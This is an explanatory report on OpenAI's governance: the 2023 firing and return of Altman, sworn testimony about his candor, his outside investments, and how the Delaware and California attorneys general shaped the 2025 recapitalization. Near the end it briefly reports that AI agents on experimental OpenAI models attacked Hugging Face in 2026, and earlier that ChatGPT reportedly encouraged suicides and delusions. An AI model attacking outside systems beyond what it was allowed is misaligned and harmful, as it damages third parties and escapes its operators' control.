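The directors also prepared badly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against the mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of the Charter, since OpenAI had promised to benefit humanity, not to preserve itself, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose careers and savings were in the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he thought the answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

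On the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have let the work continue without Altman, with Anthropic taking over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side first proposed it. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have resembled the Charter's promise to stop competing with and assist another project close to building AGI, although Anthropic was not clearly close in 2023.

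Murati's conduct suggests that the firing might not have lasted even if the board had explained it. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, so she knew the case as well as anyone. Yet in recorded testimony covered by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said she still wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The board would have had a better chance with a successor ready, a documented case and some support among the senior staff. It would still have had to persuade employees to give up, or at least risk, a large payout over a question of trust between Altman and the directors.

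### What WilmerHale found and what OpenAI published

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the events. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the result, with a summary of a few hundred words. According to the summary, WilmerHale reached these conclusions:

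- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the firing.
- The board's public statement accurately gave its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The board acted on a shortened schedule, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
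- The board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to the board and elected three more directors. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

OpenAI presented this as clearing Altman, but the published findings do not go that far. Very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to fire him, so conduct that "did not mandate removal" could still have given the board a good reason to fire him. If WilmerHale decided whether Altman had misled the directors, OpenAI did not publish the answer. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* quotes Taylor as describing a "significant breakdown in trust", a phrase that assigns no blame.

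The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had released no written report on the review, which surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. The committee's two members were judging whether Altman should have been fired, yet they owed their seats to the deal that brought him back. Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to protect them, testified that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence, though he felt too removed from the review to judge its integrity.

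### Sworn testimony about Altman's candor

Most of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains, so no court has ruled on whether Altman was honest with the board. Even so, their testimony is more detailed than anything OpenAI has published.

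The former directors testified that they removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", much the same reason they gave in 2023 (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" in her recorded testimony (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

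Zilis, who was on the board from 2020 to 2023, testified that directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be such a success, which may explain why nobody thought to consult the board. But ChatGPT was the most consequential product in the company's history, and the directors were responsible for seeing that OpenAI released its technology safely.

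Murati worked with Altman every day and had the most direct knowledge. She was concerned that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was sometimes deceptive, set executives against each other and undermined her. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports her most serious example, that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board.

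This can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not cause the firing. The directors may have had no complaint about a particular product but been unable to rely on what Altman told them, including about safety procedures. For a board whose main job is to keep AI development safe, being unable to rely on the CEO is close to a safety concern itself.

Sutskever's evidence sounds the most damaging but was gathered the least rigorously. He wrote a 52-page memo for the outside directors, which begins by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, fearing that Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with the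 other people in them. One account concerned the same kind of safety review, for GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the model had gone through it. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had learned no facts that changed his view.

Sutskever was still critical of Altman at the trial. Reuters, in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), reported his testimony that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The headline differs slightly from the deposition, which shows that Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

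Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman of lying or misleading people. They are not four independent sources, because much of what Sutskever gave the directors came from Murati. But the complaint about ChatGPT doesn't depend on Murati, and Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, supports it.

Several witnesses also have their own interests. Murati and Sutskever founded companies that compete with OpenAI. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Toner and McCauley have an interest in defending their decision to fire Altman. But Sutskever also had reasons to favor OpenAI, since he held a stake in it worth about $7 billion and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

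Altman denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to Wang, and he attributed the conflict to misunderstandings. He called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson and his removal an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said he believed so. He did not agree with the four witnesses, though he said he did not know what they had testified.

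The documents add less than the trial's length would suggest. Jurors saw a 2017 message in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not trusted his judgment during negotiations over OpenAI's structure, and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". The message shows that two close colleagues had doubts six years before the firing, but not that Altman lied. The text exchange that drew the most jokes was even less informative. During his brief removal, Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

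Other charges are supported by weaker evidence. Toner said in a May 2024 interview, not under oath, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" by him. Sutskever wrote in his memo that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He got that claim from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

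Taken together, the sworn evidence makes it likely that Altman told colleagues inconsistent things and told the board less than it needed to know. It is harder to establish whether he meant to deceive. The best evidence of his intent would be accounts from the people directly involved in each episode, which the old board never collected.

### Altman's outside investments

Altman's financial interests are easier to verify, because Musk's lawyers showed the jury a list of them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) that the list covered nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The values below are from the end of 2025. The details of the Reddit deal and Altman's share of Helion come from GeekWire.

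| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | About $1.7 billion, roughly a third of the company | A 2024 agreement on future power supply and another agreement in March 2026 |
| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million | A deal; terms not reported |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-aging drugs | $258 million | A deal; terms not reported |
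| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold by the end of 2025; worth over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | A $200 million data deal in May 2024 |

The other four were Lattice, Humane, Formation Bio and Software Applications. A larger contract does not always mean a larger conflict of interest. The Cerebras deal is by far the largest in the table, but Altman's stake there is less than 1/500 of his stake in Helion.

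Helion, a fusion company with no revenue, is the serious case. No company has shown that fusion can produce power commercially. Altman chaired Helion's board until March 2026, while by his own account he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Investors had last valued it at $5.4 billion. At the proposed valuation, his stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper, though Helion had not opened a plant. According to the same report, some employees avoided a chat channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

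Altman responds that he recused himself from the decisions. He told the court that his recusal applied to "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for the deal. He took part in the Reddit negotiations because, he said, the board had asked him to, as the person with the most context. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve the final terms.

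Staying out of the vote roughly follows the charity rule for directors with a personal interest in a deal. Zilis's testimony, in another day of Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), supports Altman on that point. She said that Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion, that the board knew, and that neither man voted. Yet she found the proposal "super out of left field", a large bet on unproven technology. A chief executive who stays out of the vote can still decide which companies the board hears about, and his subordinates know which ones he has a stake in.

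The rule also works only if the directors know about all the interests. The committee, again quoting the Journal, wrote that the old board knew too little about Altman's investments to tell how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. The OpenAI Startup Fund gives this some support. Altman legally owned the fund, which invests in young AI companies under OpenAI's name, and Toner said he had not told the board. OpenAI called his ownership temporary, said he had no financial interest in the fund, and moved control to another manager in spring 2024. If that is right, Altman probably gained nothing, but the charity's directors should have known who owned a fund that carried its name.

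As of May 2026 Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI. Part of the original appeal of this arrangement was that he would have no shares whose price might tempt him to favor investors over the mission. But when OpenAI signs a contract with a company he owns, he gains through that company and loses nothing if OpenAI overpays. Musk's lawyer also accused him of misleading the Senate in 2023, when he testified that he had no equity in OpenAI and did not mention an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. Brockman has the opposite incentives because he holds a stake of nearly $30 billion. He also owns part of Altman's family fund and shares in two startups that Altman backed, so he is a poor choice to take over when Altman steps aside.

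OpenAI has revealed little about how its board handles conflicts of interest. According to the Journal, the new directors created an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers, but OpenAI did not disclose the details. The House committee asked for a briefing and every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015, due by 22 May 2026. Without such records, outsiders cannot tell whether the audit committee has ever turned down a deal.

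### Who has to rely on Altman's word

Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to Garfinkle. When donors provided most of the money, a chief executive who withheld information from his board mainly harmed the charity. Now withholding it would also harm investors, who have no seat at the nonprofit's meetings and get much of their information from OpenAI's management.

One point in Altman's favor is that WilmerHale found the firing did not arise from concerns about OpenAI's finances or what it had told investors, and the trial testimony was about his dealings with directors and colleagues. OpenAI cut its revenue guidance sharply in September 2026, but companies miss forecasts for many reasons, and there is no public evidence that Altman misled anyone about it.

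Regulators depend on Altman indirectly. The attorneys general who supervise the nonprofit rely on its directors, who mostly have other jobs and learn about the business from its executives. A safety committee can halt a risky model only if someone tells it about the risk. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pointed out that Altman runs both the Foundation and the company, and asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman said. The other directors would have to fire him, using the same power that failed to keep him out in 2023.

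The planned stock listing has attracted scrutiny from officials with no role in supervising the charity. On 12 May 2026 ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares, to examine OpenAI's filings closely. In announcing the letter, the West Virginia Attorney General accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", an allegation that no court or regulator has upheld. Much of it seems to rest on an April investigation by the Wall Street Journal, which prompted both this letter and the House inquiry, according to *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. In July a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, writing in Fortune (2026), urged the commission to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks.

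The attorneys general also wrote that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI, as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports. This problem does not depend on whether Altman is honest. Many such funds invest through pooled vehicles that follow a stock index and must buy whatever enters it. A venture investor who doubts Altman can ask for stricter terms or keep its money, but a retired teacher whose pension tracks the index would own a little of OpenAI regardless.

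## How did two attorneys general change OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI's first recapitalization plan, published in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were reviewing OpenAI's plans, and neither sued. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two offices then spent almost six months negotiating what that control would include.

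### Three versions of the plan

In the December plan, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and hire its own staff for charitable work. OpenAI said it needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness".

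In the May revision, OpenAI (2025) kept the planned public benefit corporation and ordinary shares but left the nonprofit in control. Altman told employees that the company would remove its profit caps. He thought the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. The announcement did not define the nonprofit's control, and most of the detail came with the final deal on 28 October.

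| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 revision | Deal of 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the PBC | A minority shareholder's vote | "Control", at first undefined | Sole right to appoint directors, power to remove them, approval of safety decisions |
| PBC directors' duty | Balance the mission against other interests | The same | The same, except that only the mission counts on safety and security |
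| Profit caps | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | A "big shareholder"; amount open | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Majority of independent PBC directors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| OpenAI Charter | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The PBC publishes it and follows its principles |
| Attorneys general's reach into the business | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's board | Through the Foundation's board and a list of specific commitments |

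Both sides credit the attorneys general with the change of course. The Delaware announcement attributed OpenAI's May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of its discussions with them.

OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the votes with the nonprofit. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, partly to fend off a hostile takeover, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). This could explain why the nonprofit kept the power to choose directors, but not the safety terms, which don't help against a takeover. Those terms are therefore the clearest sign of the attorneys general's influence.

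### How the review worked

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review because of news reports about the restructuring on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before OpenAI published its first plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted the safety mission to come before investors' interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the deal to treat the nonprofit fairly in money and in access to technology. A state legal office can hardly value a company like OpenAI by itself, so without Moelis she would have had to depend on figures from OpenAI's advisers.

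California's investigation may have started even earlier. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said it had lasted a year and a half, which would date its start to the spring of 2024. The Markup (2025) reported in January that his office, which has authority over charitable assets in California, had asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the charity.

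Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization, though neither approved it. OpenAI could then proceed without expecting either of them to sue on the public's behalf. That assurance mattered because OpenAI's investors had set deadlines for the restructuring, and even an unsuccessful suit could have caused serious damage if it lasted past them.

OpenAI had some leverage too. The Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had raised the possibility of leaving California if the restructuring failed. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* contrasts this with Altman's account that he had assured Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. OpenAI's lawyers also reserved the argument that only Delaware may govern OpenAI's internal affairs. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, they declined to discuss the point while the two sides were cooperating, but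 he could expect them to raise it if he sued.

The review also covered matters that had little to do with corporate structure. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and that its charitable mission required it to release AI safely. Bonta spoke with Altman about children's safety that month and came away "encouraged", according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). On 27 October, the day OpenAI signed the California memorandum, it announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. Any company would have faced consumer-protection law over such reports, but OpenAI also had to deal with officials who were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring.

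### The campaign against the plan

The coalition Not for Private Gain, which wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April 2025, included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Its legal argument began with *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. The coalition argued that control of a leading AI company serves OpenAI's purpose in a way that money cannot.

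Not for Private Gain argued that even a fair price would not make the sale of control lawful. It compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The coalition also warned the attorneys general that they would lose their authority over the business if the plan went ahead.

OpenAI had also not explained why removing the profit caps required the nonprofit to give up control. Its one direct argument was that the existing structure stopped the board from considering investors' interests. The coalition answered that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so helped the mission.

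The coalition's reasoning depends on how much power the nonprofit's control gave it in practice. The board had failed to make its dismissal of Altman last, so it was perhaps giving up less than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. The coalition partly allowed for this by asking for directors with no stake in the business and a board with its own staff and budget.

A second group, of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. It wanted him to block the restructuring, have OpenAI's charitable assets properly valued and give them to charities independent of OpenAI. The lawyers' answer, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), is dated 15 May. Its main points were these:

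- The nonprofit was not converting or selling anything, and it would keep the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors.
- Its charitable assets were mainly its interests in the for-profit, which it still owned. In 2019 it had transferred earlier assets at a price based on an independent valuation.
- Many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion.
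- Another charity, the Mozilla Foundation, controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

The first point was correct by then, but only because OpenAI had changed its plan ten days earlier. The petitioners had described the December plan accurately. The Mozilla comparison shows that a charity can lawfully control a company, but not whether OpenAI's nonprofit could agree to weaker control than it already had.

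In a letter of 12 May, the Not for Private Gain coalition had already explained why nonprofit "control" was not enough. A PBC's directors have the same balancing duty whoever appoints them, so if the nonprofit fired a director for favoring profit, the replacement might make the same decision. The coalition wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to put the mission first in everything, as the old operating agreement had. It also wanted the nonprofit to have the power to fire directors and executives, or some other way to enforce the mission.

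The attorneys general obtained a final deal in which OpenAI's mission comes first on safety and security and the nonprofit can remove directors. On most other business decisions, including lobbying and pricing, directors still balance the mission against other interests, such as shareholders' returns.

Public Citizen rejected the revised plan altogether. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023, even though the nonprofit formally controlled it. On that view, keeping the existing arrangement would leave the nonprofit with very little actual control.

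### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025. Two weeks later it signed the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025).

The Foundation holds Class N stock, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. Under the PBC's certificate, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director, although the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to shares, removing a director without the Foundation's support at closing, when it held 26 percent of the stock, would have required the holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining stock to agree. That fraction will fall if new share issues dilute the Foundation.

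**Matters that need the Foundation's consent.** While it holds Class N stock, the PBC must get its written approval to:

- change the PBC's stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with exceptions for some Class B stock;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

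These powers mostly let the Foundation block a change in who controls OpenAI. They give it no say over ordinary products, prices or budgets, which it could direct under the old structure.

The PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives its information.

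The committee has broad powers, but outsiders cannot easily determine their exact scope. The PBC must give it "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization. OpenAI described that practice in a September 2024 board resolution, which it had not published when the coalition assessed the deal. The coalition also doubted that part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without their own staff.

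**Independent directors.** A majority of the PBC's board must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who qualifies. Obsolete cites two watchdog groups that found possible conflicts involving Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, who each ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could profit from its growth. Altman was not independent because he was an employee. If the watchdogs were right about the other three, only four of the eight directors at closing were independent, one short of a majority.

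OpenAI also had a year to find a second Foundation director who would not serve on the PBC's board. It met the deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as critics acknowledge in *OpenAI Report Card*.

The PBC must provide the Foundation with whatever staff, research and AI models the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

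The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule for PBCs. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC managers four times a year. These meetings could be the most useful part of the memorandum, because an official who already knows the business can recognize a problem sooner.

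The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new PBC mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only when the notice includes all material facts. The attorney general's office may hire experts, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. The office has no veto, so to stop a change it would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

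### Where Delaware's statement differs

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, while Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI. The two documents are nearly the same in substance. The coalition's notes match most of Delaware's paragraphs to California's, including those on safety, independent directors, meetings and notice. California's memorandum adds a promise by OpenAI to keep both headquarters in the state, and its recitals mention thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. The headquarters promise is subject to the boards' fiduciary duties and to the Foundation's ability to advance the mission.

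One of Jennings's lawyers called the Charter "one of the key concessions". That is optimistic, because the PBC already had the Charter on its website and did not write it into its certificate of incorporation. The coalition welcomed the concession but pointed out that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival would not legally bind the PBC unless OpenAI added it to the certificate.

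Delaware's role may still matter more in a dispute over directors, because OpenAI could hardly use its internal affairs argument against Jennings.

### How binding the commitments are

Bonta's promise not to object holds only if the information OpenAI gave his office was accurate, left out no material fact, and has not been made out of date by a material change. The office relied "expressly and solely" on that information and on OpenAI's representations, and it reserved all its rights. If OpenAI misled it, the office could reopen the matter, but it would first have to find out, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence.

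Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and both agreed to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines or automatic penalties, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach. A court could fairly easily order OpenAI to publish a missing report, but undoing a recapitalization after investors had bought new shares would be much harder.

The largest gap is that the memorandum makes it difficult to end nonprofit control quietly but does not forbid it. The Foundation's right to appoint directors and its consent rights last only as long as it holds the Class N stock, and its own board can decide to give up those shares. At closing, all but one of that board's members also sat on the board of the PBC. The directors would still owe their duties to the mission, however, and surrendering the shares would almost certainly count as a change of control,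 which requires 21 days' notice. Either attorney general could then sue.

Reactions to the deal depended on what people compared it with. The coalition called it a substantial improvement on the December plan and a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier management of the business, and both descriptions seem right. Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is unfair, since Delaware's review took more than a year. He was right that the memorandum could not decide Musk's case, and its terms leave other litigation unaffected.

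The same terms left California free to use its other powers. In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued the Foundation and the PBC (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

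The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses with no charitable origin. For an incident like this, those laws have an advantage over the memorandum because they let the state seek civil penalties.

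### Attempts to block or reverse the deal

California's legislature briefly considered a bill to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. Diane Papan, a Democratic assemblymember, introduced the text of AB 501 in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) says the bill would have barred startup nonprofits with at least $100 million in revenue over any five years from converting or making asset sales worth more than $100 million. The bill did not name OpenAI but would have applied to it. On 3 April, about ten days after filing, Papan replaced the whole text with provisions on aircraft liens, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025).

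After the deal closed, opponents proposed a California ballot initiative. Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity filed it on 1 December 2025. Ramarao is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024 (Ballotpedia, 2025). The original text would have created a state board to oversee research charities with more than $1 billion in assets. According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, the board's members would have included a Nobel laureate, professors and up to two former employees of a regulated organization. The board could have reversed any conversion since 1 January 2024, including OpenAI's if the recapitalization counted as one.

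The official summary of the amended version, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), no longer mentions reversal. It describes a seven-member board that would define the charitable obligations of certain nonprofit research organizations and their for-profit companies. Companies developing advanced AI would need the board's approval before materially expanding what their technology can do. Neither attorney general had obtained anything comparable, because their terms leave the power to stop a model with a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit. A second proposed initiative, described in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, would have given a state commission a similar power over AI companies organized as public benefit corporations or nonprofits.

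Ramarao needed 546,651 signatures by 3 August 2026, according to the California Secretary of State. To reach the November 2026 ballot, she needed them much sooner, because counties had to finish verifying them by 25 June. Even a successful measure would probably have led to a lawsuit over whether a California board can reorganize two Delaware corporations. OpenAI's lawyers had set aside the same question in May 2025.

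## Was the nonprofit fairly paid for what it gave up?

In the recapitalization, OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged an uncertain claim on enormous future profits for shares with a known value. The exchange looks good for the nonprofit if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1 trillion, and bad if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders described. A firmer answer would require knowing the total that investors could have collected under their profit caps, but OpenAI negotiated those caps privately with each investor.

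| | Before the recapitalization | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Authority over the whole business | Class N stock, with the right to appoint directors and block certain changes |
| Profits | Everything above the investors' caps | 26% of OpenAI Group, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares |
| AGI | The nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had built it | An independent panel verifies it |

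Microsoft received a slightly larger stake than the nonprofit. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion, about ten times what the company had invested. This doesn't prove that the nonprofit got a bad bargain, because under the old structure Microsoft would have collected its profits, up to a cap, before the nonprofit received anything. But the recapitalization removed that cap, and profits above it had belonged to the nonprofit.

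### How the warrant works

The Foundation's warrant lets it buy more shares at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive these shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it will get more of them the further the price exceeds that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year.

The warrant appears to depend only on the share price at the end of the 15 years, in October 2040. If the shares rose twelvefold by 2035 and then fell to eight times their original price, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant.

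It is unclear how much the warrant could pay. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reaches a $5 trillion valuation, ten times its valuation at closing. An ordinary warrant with a purchase price set at the $5 trillion valuation would be worth almost nothing when OpenAI reached it, so either the milestone releases a block of shares all at once, or the purchase price is lower than the milestone.

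OpenAI valued the Foundation's holdings in its tax filing for 2025. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times article. The nonprofit started the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. If so, OpenAI valued the warrant at about a fifth of the value of the shares the Foundation already owned.

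### When the old claim would have been worth more

Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for all its owners, and let C be the most that investors and employees could collect under their caps. The old structure gave the nonprofit V − C, or nothing if V was below C. The new stake gives it 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, which means V = C / 0.74.

If C is $1 trillion, the break-even point is about $1.35 trillion. That figure for C is only an assumption, and the break-even point moves in proportion to it. A C of $500 billion gives about $680 billion, and a C of $2 trillion gives $2.7 trillion. With C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit's claims compare as follows:

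| Eventual value of OpenAI | Old claim | New stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported is just below this break-even point. The nonprofit could still have been underpaid, because a valuation averages good and bad outcomes, and the old claim paid only in the good ones. Suppose OpenAI has a 90 percent chance of being worth $250 billion and a 10 percent chance of being worth $10 trillion, for an average of about $1.2 trillion. The old claim would be worth $900 billion on average, and the new stake about $320 billion. But the old claim would have a 90 percent chance of paying nothing, while the new stake would pay at least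 $65 billion in either case.

Which claim is better therefore depends partly on what the charity wants the money for. Taylor presented the deal as giving the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A charity that wants to fund research or safety work in the next few years has good reason to prefer shares it can eventually sell. If the nonprofit mainly cares about who gets the wealth from AGI, it should care most about the outcomes in the last row of the table, where it gave up the most.

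The formula also leaves out several things that could change the answer.

The Economist reported that the caps were to rise by 20 percent a year. At that rate, a C of $1 trillion would grow to about $6.2 trillion in ten years. If OpenAI were then worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $3.8 trillion under the old structure, instead of the $9 trillion it would get with fixed caps. After 15 years C would exceed $15 trillion, and the nonprofit would get nothing from a $10 trillion OpenAI. If The Economist was right, OpenAI had already given away much of the nonprofit's claim before the recapitalization.

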